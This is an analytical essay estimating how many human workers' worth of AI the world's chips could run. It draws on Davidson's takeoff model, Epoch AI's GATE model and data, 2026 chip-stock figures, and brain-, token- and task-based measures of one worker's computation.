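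Davidson warns that if the training requirement is very low (below 1e28 FLOP), there may not be enough AGIs to speed up research and development much. This threshold applies to AI research, which needs far fewer workers than the whole economy. At 1e28 FLOP and a fixed running requirement, 320,000 AGIs would outnumber 50,000 researchers on leading AI software by about six to one. But in his model, only about a fifth of the world's computing ever goes to AIs that do software research. That leaves 64,000 AGIs for this work, only slightly more than the number of human researchers.

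If the running requirement is fixed, a shortage for the whole economy would begin at a training requirement about 10,000 times higher than the one in his warning. In a simplified calculation in the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson assumes there will be enough computing to automate tasks once AI can perform them, but he adds that this "is not true when AGI training requirements are low".

A shortage would then also affect AI that falls short of AGI. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks takes 100 to 1,000 times less computation to train than AGI, or at most 1e28 FLOP if AGI takes 1e30. If each copy of such an AI needed 1e16 FLOP/s, there would be enough computing power for 320,000 copies, which could replace very few of the 700 million workers in question. Even if each copy needed only a hundredth as much, there would be enough for only 32 million copies.

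The assumption that the largest training run takes a tenth of the world's computing probably makes these shortages look worse than they would be. In 2023, Davidson thought developers could still increase that share by three or four orders of magnitude. If AGI takes little computation to train, somebody might train it before the share reaches a tenth. With a share of one thousandth, the world would have 100 times as much computing relative to the training run. If training took 1e28 FLOP, there would then be enough computing to run 32 million AI workers instead of 320,000, which is plenty for AI research but still less than 1% of the number of employed people.

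### What better algorithms change

Better algorithms let each chip run more AGIs, but they also let developers train the first AGI sooner, when there are fewer chips. If software progress reduces the computation needed for training and for running AGI by the same factor, these effects cancel out, and the number of AGIs that can run when the first one is trained stays the same.

For example, if algorithms became 1,000 times as efficient as those of 2020, training would take 1e33 physical FLOP instead of 1e36, and running one AGI would take 1e13 FLOP/s instead of 1e16. A developer could train the AGI when the world had a thousandth of the computing otherwise needed, but each chip could run 1,000 times as many copies, so the total would again be 32 trillion. In Davidson's model, too, the number of AGIs rises in proportion to both the quality of software and the quantity of chips.

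The number of AGIs at the start changes if an improvement affects only training. For instance, a new method might let a model learn from much less data without reducing the computation needed to run it. If training took 1,000 times less computation and running the model took the same amount, the initial number of AGIs would fall from 32 trillion to 32 billion. If training took a million times less, the number would fall to 32 million, and there would be a severe shortage. The improvement wouldn't necessarily be bad for automation, because AGI would arrive earlier, though with fewer copies at first.

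Many improvements probably fall in between. A better design can let a smaller model do the same job, which reduces the computation needed for both training and running it. But by the square-root rule, a thousandfold cut in training computation reduces running computation only 32-fold. The number of AGIs at the start then also falls 32-fold, to one trillion.

Equal cuts in the computation needed for training and running also become harder to believe as they get larger. If software progress cut both by a factor of a million, one AGI would need only 1e10 FLOP/s, and a single H100 could run 100,000 of them. Davidson's simulation caps software progress, but a surplus of 10 trillion AGIs still relies on the computation for running falling as fast as the computation for training throughout. It is safer to use the physical computation needed when the AGI is trained. The formula works just as well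 with those figures, and they avoid a guess about how much computation the same AI would have needed in 2020.

### Early and late AGI

A low training requirement makes AGI arrive sooner and leaves fewer chips to run it. In Davidson's simulations, full automation arrives in 2038 if training requires 1e33 FLOP, 2044 if it requires 1e36 and 2050 if it requires 1e39, though he also assumed a wider gap between partial and full automation at the higher requirements. If training used a tenth of the world's computing and the computing needed to run each AGI were the same in all three cases, there would be enough to run 32 billion, 32 trillion and 32 quadrillion AGIs respectively. The dates depend on his 2023 expectations for investment growth, but a lower requirement would still mean earlier AGI and fewer chips to run it if investment grew faster.

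This resembles Sandberg's argument from 2010 that AI would arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late. In Davidson's model, though, capabilities rise faster if AGI takes less computation to train. In a shorter post about his results, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he calls his median estimate of 1e36 FLOP for training AGI "pretty large". If his median were about 1e31, he would give about a 40% chance that AI goes from automating 20% of cognitive work to automating all of it in under a year, and about a 70% chance that it does so in under three years. When AGI is easy to train, AI that can do 20% of cognitive work isn't much easier, and developers can get from there to AGI quickly by spending more.

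Full automation in these forecasts requires AI that is capable enough and enough copies of it. In the full simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% automation was 1.7 years with the lower training requirements and 2.9 years with the original ones. So in this model, even when there are too few chips for early AGI, the shortage doesn't usually last long enough to make the whole transition slower. That result depends on chips and software improving very fast around the time of AGI.

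AGI could also come late for reasons other than computation. Developers might have to wait for better data, or for an idea that more computing power can't replace. Chips would keep accumulating during the wait. Before AI speeds anything up, Davidson expects both worldwide spending on computing and the amount of computing per dollar to double about every three years. At those rates, if AGI came five years later than the training requirement implied, there would be about ten times as much computing power to run it.

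### Objections to the model

Davidson acknowledges that his model doesn't treat data and training environments as separate inputs. Critics argue that copyright lawsuits, or a web full of AI-written text, could delay AGI by years, or that present methods might never produce AI that reasons reliably in new situations, however much computation is used. These are serious objections to his dates, but they mostly imply a larger surplus of AGIs, because a delay would give the world more time to build chips.

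*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed review of Davidson's report, raises an objection that points the other way. The reviewer doesn't trust estimates that compare the brain's computation with that of artificial neural networks, and wouldn't be surprised if a network could match the brain with 1% as many connections. A model 100 times smaller would need 1/100 as much computation to run and, by the square-root rule, 1/10,000 as much to train. The number of AGIs would therefore fall from 32 trillion to 320 billion, which is still far more than enough to replace human cognitive work.

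The reviewer also thought that some new trick could "push us rapidly over the finish line" within a few years. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If AGI needed only such a trick, it might not take much more computation to train than the largest runs of the day, which fall in the rows of the table where a shortage is likely. Davidson considers such sudden progress possible but unlikely. He gives about a 6% chance to a jump, somewhere around the human range, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

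The reviewer also objects to the definition of effective compute. It multiplies physical compute by a single number for software, which implies that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs by the same factor. The review cites experiments by Droppo and Elibol, who trained two kinds of neural network on recorded speech: the older LSTM and the transformer, which most of today's language models use. The two did equally well with about 3.5e18 FLOP of training, and the transformer's advantage grew as compute increased beyond that. If that trend continued, the advantage would grow by another factor of 150 between 1e24 and 1e36 FLOP.

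The reviewer calculates that with three more advances like this before AGI, the usual method would underestimate software progress by a factor of several million. AGI would then take several million times less physical compute to train than Davidson's model implies. If the compute needed to run each AGI fell only by the square root of that factor, the number of AGIs would drop from 32 trillion to around 17 billion, which is still enough at about five times the employed population. If it didn't fall at all, there would be only about 10 million AGIs. The extrapolation goes twelve orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so the exact numbers mean little, but they show how much a surplus depends on AGI also taking less compute to run.

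Critics have also found that the model, oddly, makes easy tasks easier to automate when the hardest tasks get harder. Its code calculates the requirement for automating easy tasks from the gap in difficulty between 20% and 100% automation. If full automation becomes 1,000 times harder and 20% automation stays the same, the requirement for automating 5% of tasks falls by a factor of 12, and the surge in investment comes more than two years earlier. One defence is that if tasks are widely spaced in difficulty above 20%, they are probably widely spaced below it too. The problem affects the dates much more than the number of AGIs, which depends only on the two requirements and the share of computing used for training.

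The broader criticism is that the model's equations may not describe how AI development works, even if Davidson chose their values carefully. The reviewer suggested running the model from 2012 to see whether it predicts the following ten years. Davidson had set many of the values with those years in mind, so passing would be only weak evidence for the model. This criticism applies less to the estimate of the number of AGIs than to the forecasts, because the estimate takes only a multiplication and a division.

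### Could one AGI need thousands of chips?

Some doubts are about how much computing power AGI would need to run. The first AGI might be so large that it needs 250 servers with 16 chips each. At $25,000 a chip, the hardware would cost $100 million. If the AGI did the work of ten outstanding people, that would be $10 million per person, hardly cheaper than training people. Manufacturers would have to make far more chips, far more cheaply, before AGI could replace many workers, which would give the world some warning.

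The model already includes the computation needed to run AGIs, which is far less than the computation needed to train one. With Davidson's best guesses, training an AGI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more computation than running one for a working year of 250 eight-hour days. Anyone with enough computing power to train an AGI could therefore run a great many as workers.

Both arguments can be right, for different training requirements. If the chips are H100s, using 4,000 of them to do the work of ten people takes 4e17 FLOP/s per worker, or 40 times Davidson's running requirement. At a training requirement of 1e36 FLOP, the world could still run 800 billion workers. At 1e30 FLOP it could run only 800,000, which is the shortage the objection describes. An AGI that took so little computation to train and so much to run would be unusual, because a model large enough to need that much computation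 to run would normally take far more to train. But this could happen if a modest-sized model reached human level only by thinking for a very long time about each task.

Relatedly, the reviewer complained that Davidson had switched off the trade-off between training and running in the version under review. If developers can make up for a smaller training run by using more computation for each task, they are likely to use some of the surplus to reach AGI earlier.

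### GATE, a later model

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's own model of AI automation, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Like Davidson's model, it uses effective compute and lets users set how much of it full automation requires, so the result can be a shortage or a surplus depending on the values they enter. The two models differ mainly in how they handle investment decisions and the compute for running AI.

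In *GATE*, the amount of work AI can do depends on the compute available for both training and running it. Epoch distinguishes between the share of tasks that AI can automate (the "extensive margin") and the number of "digital workers" available for those tasks (the "intensive margin"). Compute used to train a larger model cannot be used to run more copies of existing ones. As automation proceeds, AI workers can also come to need fewer resources for the same task.

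Davidson admits that he used "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes before and after the world recognizes AI's potential. Epoch replaced these with an imaginary planner who divides the economy's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the total value of consumption over time. A planner who expects AGI to be valuable has a reason to build the chips to run it before it arrives. This would reduce a shortage, though real companies may not coordinate as well or foresee AGI as confidently. Users of Epoch's model can therefore add uncertainty about how much compute automation needs, which Epoch expects to lower investment, and can make the planner underinvest in research whose benefits go partly to others.

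*GATE* assumes that expanding computing and other capital quickly is costly. This matters most when the training requirement is low, because the many chips still needed after the first AGI can't all be built at once. *GATE* also includes limits on energy and on the heat that very large amounts of computation would release into the environment. Those limits are more likely to matter when the training requirement is high, because trillions of AGIs would need an enormous amount of power unless each took very little computation to run.

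Some of the objections to Davidson's model also apply to *GATE*. Epoch acknowledges that *GATE* leaves out the availability and quality of data, and that a single measure of algorithmic progress can't show how the benefit of an improvement varies with the scale of computation. *GATE* also treats work as a fixed set of tasks and doesn't separate cognitive tasks from manual ones, so its figures for full automation can't be compared directly with the number of AGIs needed for cognitive work alone.

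## How many human workers' worth of AI could the computers of 2026 run?

Analysts can estimate how many workers' worth of AI the chips that already exist could run if a developer finished an AGI tomorrow, without guessing how much compute its training would require. They know the total computing power of those chips to within a factor of about two. Estimates of the compute needed to run one worker's worth of AI differ by many orders of magnitude, and this causes nearly all the disagreement about the number of workers.

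### The world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents. This counts chips sold by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the typical delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

Epoch gets the total by adding up the sales of the five largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These companies don't consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch estimates sales from revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and occasional disclosures. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Epoch doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, but this matters little so far because most of the stock is new. Emberson calculated in *Global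 AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's rated 8-bit speed as 1.98e15 FLOP/s. The 1e15 FLOP/s used here is the H100's 16-bit speed. Using 16-bit speeds hardly changes the number of H100-equivalents, because most chips run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. At 16 bits, 20 million H100-equivalents can perform 2e22 FLOP/s, or 6.3e29 FLOP in a year.

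*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that the total 8-bit computing power of AI chips had risen 2.6-fold in a year. Sales had probably reached 12 or 13 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2025, so that growth would bring the total to a little over 30 million by the middle of 2026. Epoch's *Data Insights* reports that the chipmaker Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026.

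Still, 20 million is a reasonable number to use. If chips take two quarters to install, it is also how many were running in mid-2026. Using 30 million instead would raise each worker count below by 50%.

### Who uses them

No developer has more than a modest part of the stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running models. The last column compares this with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were running, assuming chips take three months to install.

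| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

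If only 12 million were running, the five together used about half. The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that capacity and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

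Much of the remaining computing power runs other kinds of AI. For example, Meta also uses its chips to select what people see on Instagram, and about half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers. Other chips run smaller companies' language models, or models that anyone can download.

Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies like these. China has a smaller share, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. That estimate is meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

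So a company that finished an AGI could start running it on perhaps a tenth of the world's chips. It would have to rent or buy the rest, or let their owners run the model.

### The largest training run is a tiny share

In Davidson's model, the largest training run uses about a tenth of a year's worth of the world's computing by the time of AGI. The real share is far smaller. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. That is 0.08% of what 20 million H100-equivalents could do in a year. The stock was perhaps half as large when xAI trained the model, which would double the share. Developers have also become more secretive, so larger runs may have taken place since. But even a run ten times the size of Grok 4's would use less than 1% of what the current stock could do in a year.

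A developer acting alone couldn't put close to a tenth of the world's yearly computing capacity into one training run. If OpenAI had used all the chips it had at the end of 2025 for a single 100-day run, at 40% of their rated speed, the run would have used 6e27 FLOP, or about 1% of that capacity. OpenAI also has customers to serve, and most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

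For a given training requirement, the world can run more AI workers if the training run uses a smaller share of its yearly computing. If a training run the size of Grok 4's produced an AGI, one copy would need about 4e13 FLOP/s to produce ten tokens per second, by the language-model formula. If that run had used a tenth of the world's yearly computing, the world's computers could run only about 4 million copies. The actual stock of computers could run 490 million at its full rated speed.

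### Measuring a worker by the brain

The oldest way to estimate the running requirement is to estimate how much computation the human brain does. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. The one he trusts most counts the signals in the brain. The brain has about 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on about 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 1e13 to 1e15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

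He also scaled up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already imitate, such as the visual cortex. A third method sets an upper limit using the brain's energy supply and the least energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 1e21. A program that works differently from the brain might need much less.

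Dividing the chips' total rated speed of 2e22 FLOP/s by the 1e15 FLOP/s each copy needs gives 20 million copies. Epoch's figures for OpenAI imply that chips reach only about a quarter of their 16-bit rating when running language models, which would leave 5 million copies. But each copy works nonstop and does the work of 4.2 employees, so 5 million copies would equal about 20 million workers. The two corrections roughly cancel, so dividing rated speed by the requirement per copy also gives the number of workers.

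Twenty million workers would be 0.6% of the world's 3.5 billion employed people. Across Carlsmith's full range, the number of workers falls from 2 billion at 1e13 FLOP/s to 200,000 at 1e17 FLOP/s.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for a lower requirement in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks the brain handles at most 1e14 signals per second and that one FLOP per signal is plenty, because a nerve cell seems to do little more than combine its inputs with simple logic. He also thinks a programmer who understood how the brain learns wouldn't need to simulate nerve cells. He compares this to multiplying two numbers directly on a laptop, which takes far less work than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. He lowers his estimate by perhaps another factor of 100 for this reason, but admits that he hasn't justified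 the number.

Byrnes calls 1e14 FLOP/s a "very conservative upper bound" on the computing power a human-level AGI needs, which would mean the computers of 2026 could run at least 200 million workers. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. However, he was asking about AGI a few years after its invention, once people had made it efficient, so the first AGI could need much more computing power. His greatest doubt is that researchers might miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

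He has also become less sure about memory. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, which would fit on a gaming card. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized thousands of books. A single gaming card couldn't hold that much, but he kept his overall conclusion.

At the other extreme, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. If an AGI needed that much, the world's AI chips could run only 20 to 200 workers. They are very unsure whether it would need that much. It could need less than the brain because it has fewer design constraints, or more because early versions of a technology tend to be poor. They give an 80% chance that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. At the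 bottom of that range, about 1e16 FLOP/s, the same chips could run 2 million workers.

The median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was in between. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts was that five years after the first AGI, matching one human worker would take 3e17 FLOP/s. At that rate, the computers of 2026 could run about 67,000 workers' worth of AI.

Existing AI systems are a reason to doubt the highest estimates. GPT-5 can do some programming tasks that take a professional an hour, and by Epoch's estimate it uses about 5e13 FLOP/s per human-equivalent worker during an eight-hour day. That is 20 times less than 1e15 and at least 2 million times less than 1e20. An AGI might still need more than GPT-5, because the tasks that AI has mastered so far may be the ones that take little computation. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, used chess as an example of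 this in a 2018 interview that Byrnes quotes. A program much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person, though people once thought the game drew on all of human intelligence.

### Measuring a worker in words

Language models work in tokens, so another approach is to estimate how many tokens a person processes in a day. The estimate depends on which activity we count. The table uses typical speeds for typing and silent reading and Epoch's figure for thinking, and assumes four tokens for every three words.

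| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 40 | 26,000 |
| Reading | 240 | 150,000 |
| Thinking | 380 | 240,000 |

Typing speed underestimates how many tokens it would take to replace a human worker, because most of the effort in writing a report or a program goes into deciding what to write. A language model that reasons before it answers also uses tokens to decide, so thinking speed is the fairer comparison. Davidson's estimate of ten tokens per second comes to 288,000 per eight-hour workday, which is close to Epoch's figure. Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100 tokens per minute comes to only 48,000.

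To generate tokens at the speed of human thought, GPT-5 would need 1e12 to 5e12 FLOP/s, which is 200 to 1,000 times less than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. But nobody knows whether one of its tokens is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than you would expect from a human translator's thinking time. On other tasks, the model writes pages of reasoning about something an expert sees at once.

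### Measuring a worker by tasks

The most direct method is to give a model work that takes a person a known time and measure how much computation it uses. METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, has timed people and models on the same software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses 30,000 tokens in that time, so by this measure GPT-5 needs 3 to 33 times as many tokens as the person.

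Milkweed's *Compute as People* also uses METR's tasks, but estimates computation from prices. About $80 of model use corresponded to 13 hours of human labour, or $6 for each hour of labour. Renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud service cost roughly twice that an hour, so Milkweed estimates that half an hour on an H100 can replace an hour of expert work. With the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024, AI could do 8 million hours of human work every hour. Milkweed concludes that the chips could replace around 1% of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers.

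Eight million hours of work per hour is equivalent to more than 8 million employees, because the chips run around the clock. One nonstop worker does as much as 4.2 employees, so the total is 34 million employees, or 3% of knowledge workers. With 20 million H100-equivalents, it would be 170 million employees.

Prices are an unreliable measure of computation, though. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid around $2 per H100-hour in 2024. At that price, $6 would buy three hours on an H100 instead of half an hour, and the estimate would fall from 170 million workers to 28 million. AI companies also charge more than their computing costs them, so the true number is probably between the two.

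Both versions of the task method count only work that the models can do. They may also leave out some of the extra computation and human checking that failures require. If a model succeeds half the time and somebody can quickly tell which attempts worked, each finished task takes on average twice as much computation as a single attempt. But if checking an attempt takes a person as long as doing the task, the model hasn't replaced any human labor.

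### How many workers could OpenAI run?

Epoch's October 2025 study of OpenAI combines thinking speed and tasks. It covers the chips that OpenAI used to run models, about 480,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch first estimated how many tokens these chips could produce. It assumed they run at 5% to 30% of their rated speed, using 4-bit arithmetic where the chip supports it and 8-bit otherwise, which gives about 1e25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably takes 1e11 to 6e11 FLOP per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

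Epoch then checked this estimate against actual use. It projected from earlier figures that ChatGPT was handling around 4 billion messages a day. If the average message was 4,000 tokens long, including any reasoning, and software using GPT-5 directly added another quarter, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two results into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google had reported 980 trillion tokens a month for its own models, or about 32 trillion a day.

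Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the 240,000 that a person thinks in a working day gives about 80 million workers. METR's tasks take 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of only 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Epoch's combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is almost exactly in the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so the thinking-speed method seems to have mainly raised the upper end. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. But Epoch stresses that OpenAI couldn't do the jobs of 7 million people, because the estimate covers only tasks GPT-5 can already perform.

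Epoch also compared its estimate of seven million workers with the brain method. At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, 1e25 FLOP a day is enough for about 100,000 workers, which Epoch calls "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate. But seven million divided by 100,000 is only 70, or about 60 before rounding. A fair comparison would also count each brain-sized worker as three, because they run 24 hours a day while Epoch's digital workers do eight hours of work. That reduces the difference to a factor of 20.

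### From OpenAI to the whole stock

Seven million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, 20 million H100-equivalents could run 290 million workers. Scaling Epoch's interval the same way gives a range of 17 million to 12.5 billion workers. Adjusting for the weekends that human workers take off would raise these numbers by 40%.

The table compares the results of all the methods with the two human workforces.

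| How to measure one worker | AI workers | Ratio to 3.5 billion employed | Ratio to 1 billion knowledge workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s | 20 to 200 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Brain, 1e15 FLOP/s | 20 million | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Brain, 1e14 FLOP/s | 200 million | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Chip-hours per task | 28 to 170 million | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| Tokens per task | 100 million to 1 billion | 0.03 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 1 |
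| Thinking speed | 3.3 billion | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Epoch's combined median | 290 million | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| Epoch's 90% interval | 17 million to 12.5 billion | 0.005 to 3.6 | 0.02 to 12.5 |

The task measures deserve the most weight, because only they compare AI's finished work with humans' finished work. They suggest that an AGI needing as much computing power as GPT-5 could have replaced between 1% and 30% of the world's workers using the chips of 2026. Thinking speed is the only measure in the table by which such an AGI would come close to replacing everyone, and it assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

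Based on Epoch's interval, a shortage of computing power in 2026 looks likely but not certain. If the interval's upper half follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 14% chance that the chips could run enough AI workers to replace all 3.5 billion employed people, and a 29% chance that they could run enough to replace the 1 billion knowledge workers. These percentages come from a simple fit and depend on all of Epoch's guesses.

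The counts also assume that every chip in the world runs AI workers. If developers kept half of their chips for research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025, Epoch's median would fall to 145 million workers. On the other hand, many chips are idle. In an estimate of how much computing China's AI services need, ChinaTalk guessed that the chips assigned to running models were busy about 55% of the time, and that only around 20% of the whole fleet was in use at any moment. Owners would have a good reason to use the idle chips if an AGI's work were worth far more than its electricity.

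### What AI agents change

Epoch's estimate is for a company that used its chips mostly to answer chat messages. An AI employee would operate more like an agent, a model that works through a long task step by step, using tools and reading the results. Agents read far more than they write. Milkweed cites figures from METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where an agent read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 500,000 in each eight-hour attempt. Each attempt cost about $123, compared with about $1,855 for a human expert.

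Most of those 29 million tokens are the same text, which the agent rereads at every step. If the chips had to process it afresh each time, an eight-hour attempt would take nearly 30 million tokens' worth of computation. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would support only 640,000 workers, and the world's 20 million H100-equivalents could run 27 million workers. Developers avoid most of this computation by caching, or keeping the results of earlier processing in memory. Memory then becomes a tighter limit than arithmetic. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, long conversations can fill a chip's fast memory, so developers have to move part of the cache to slower storage.

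FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of cached context and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent in mid-2026 could thus run about 1.8 times as many agents as one a year earlier.

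Most of the improvement came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up half the computing power but 73% of the capacity to run agents. One of them, the GB300, should run eight times as many agents as the older H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index. When Epoch checked the index against an actual model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput.

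These results raise the count, and applying a factor of 1.8 in full would take Epoch's median from 290 million workers to about 520 million, or 15% of the employed population. That is probably too high, since OpenAI already had some Blackwell chips in October 2025. It also assumes that agents need no more tokens for an hour's work than GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. If they read and reason at greater length, they could easily use up the extra capacity. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built a benchmark that measures capacity more directly. It replays real coding work to find how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt. Converting that number into workers would still require knowing how much each agent gets done in an hour.

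### Enough for AI research

The 2026 shortage applies to the whole economy, not to AI research. At Epoch's ratio, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could do the work of 25 million people if OpenAI stopped all training and experiments. That is less than 1% of the world's employed people, but far more than the number who work on AI research. Epoch estimates that the leading AI developers have about 10,000 staff combined, and not all of them do research.

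Even by the brain method, which assumes 1e15 FLOP/s per worker, the 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using to serve customers in October 2025 could run 350,000 AI workers, or 35 for every employee of the leading developers. Those workers would also need chips from the same fleet for their experiments.

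## What if the first AGI needs a great deal of computation for each task?

The estimates of tens or hundreds of millions of workers assume that an AGI would use about as much computation for an hour's work as GPT-5 does. The first AGI could need far more. A trained model that falls short of a professional can often do better if it computes for longer on each task, by reasoning at length, attempting a problem hundreds of times or checking its own answers. This is usually called inference scaling. If the first AGI relies heavily on it, the world's chips will run far fewer workers.

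### Trading training for thinking time

A developer can get better answers from a larger training run or from more computation on each task. Davidson gives an early example in his summary for Open Philanthropy. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Generating 100 answers with the small model takes about 3.3 times as much computation as generating one with the large model, plus the computation needed to choose between them, but the developer avoids training the larger model. This is worthwhile for someone who needs a few answers but not for someone who needs trillions, because the extra computation on every answer eventually exceeds the one-time saving in training.

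Davidson also cites 2021 experiments by Jones, who studied the same exchange in AI that plays board games. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson collected exchange rates for several techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by Ege Erdil, includes their figures. In the table, the first number is the factor by which training compute falls from one end of a technique's range to the other, and the second is the factor by which running compute rises.

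| Technique | Training compute | Running compute |
|---|---|---|
| Using less training data and a larger model | 16 | 5 |
| Tree search, as in game-playing AI | 40 | 40 |
| Leaving in parameters that pruning would remove | about 10 | about 10 |
| Many attempts, when answers are cheap to check | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Many attempts, when answers are costly to check | 10 | 28 |

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for using somewhat more than one order of magnitude more of the other. Developers can often combine techniques to go further. The widest range in the table is for work that is easy to check, such as a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. A lot of office work is harder to check. If somebody has to read every attempt at a business plan carefully, for example,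 the range shrinks to a factor of ten in training compute.

The 2023 figures leave out chain of thought, which has since become the main way to use more computation per task. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts showing how the model's score on the AIME maths competition rose, one with longer thinking and the other with more reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord compared their slopes. With 100 times as much thinking, the score rose from around 20% to around 80%, but 100 times as much reinforcement learning only raised it from about 33% to 66%. By that measure, a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match 100 times as much thinking.

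Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that longer thinking is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve that way. It is more cautious about the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and the slopes are based on a few points. In a separate study, a better training method more than doubled the slope of the gains from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was also a small fraction of the total cost of training at the time, so avoiding a large increase in it would have reduced the total by a much smaller factor.

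More thinking also stops helping at some point. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) describes a common practice of giving models enough tokens for their scores to level off and reporting the score at that level. METR also defines the cost of a capability as the least spending with which a model reaches a given score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score. A model whose results level off below those of a professional is not an AGI, however much is spent on running it. According to Epoch AI, earlier models could not do many of METR's tasks however long they thought, and those tasks became possible only after more reinforcement learning.

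### Why developers might split their compute evenly

Erdil used the exchange to explain an apparent coincidence, that training models and running them took about the same amount of computation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, which takes as much computation as generating 30 trillion.

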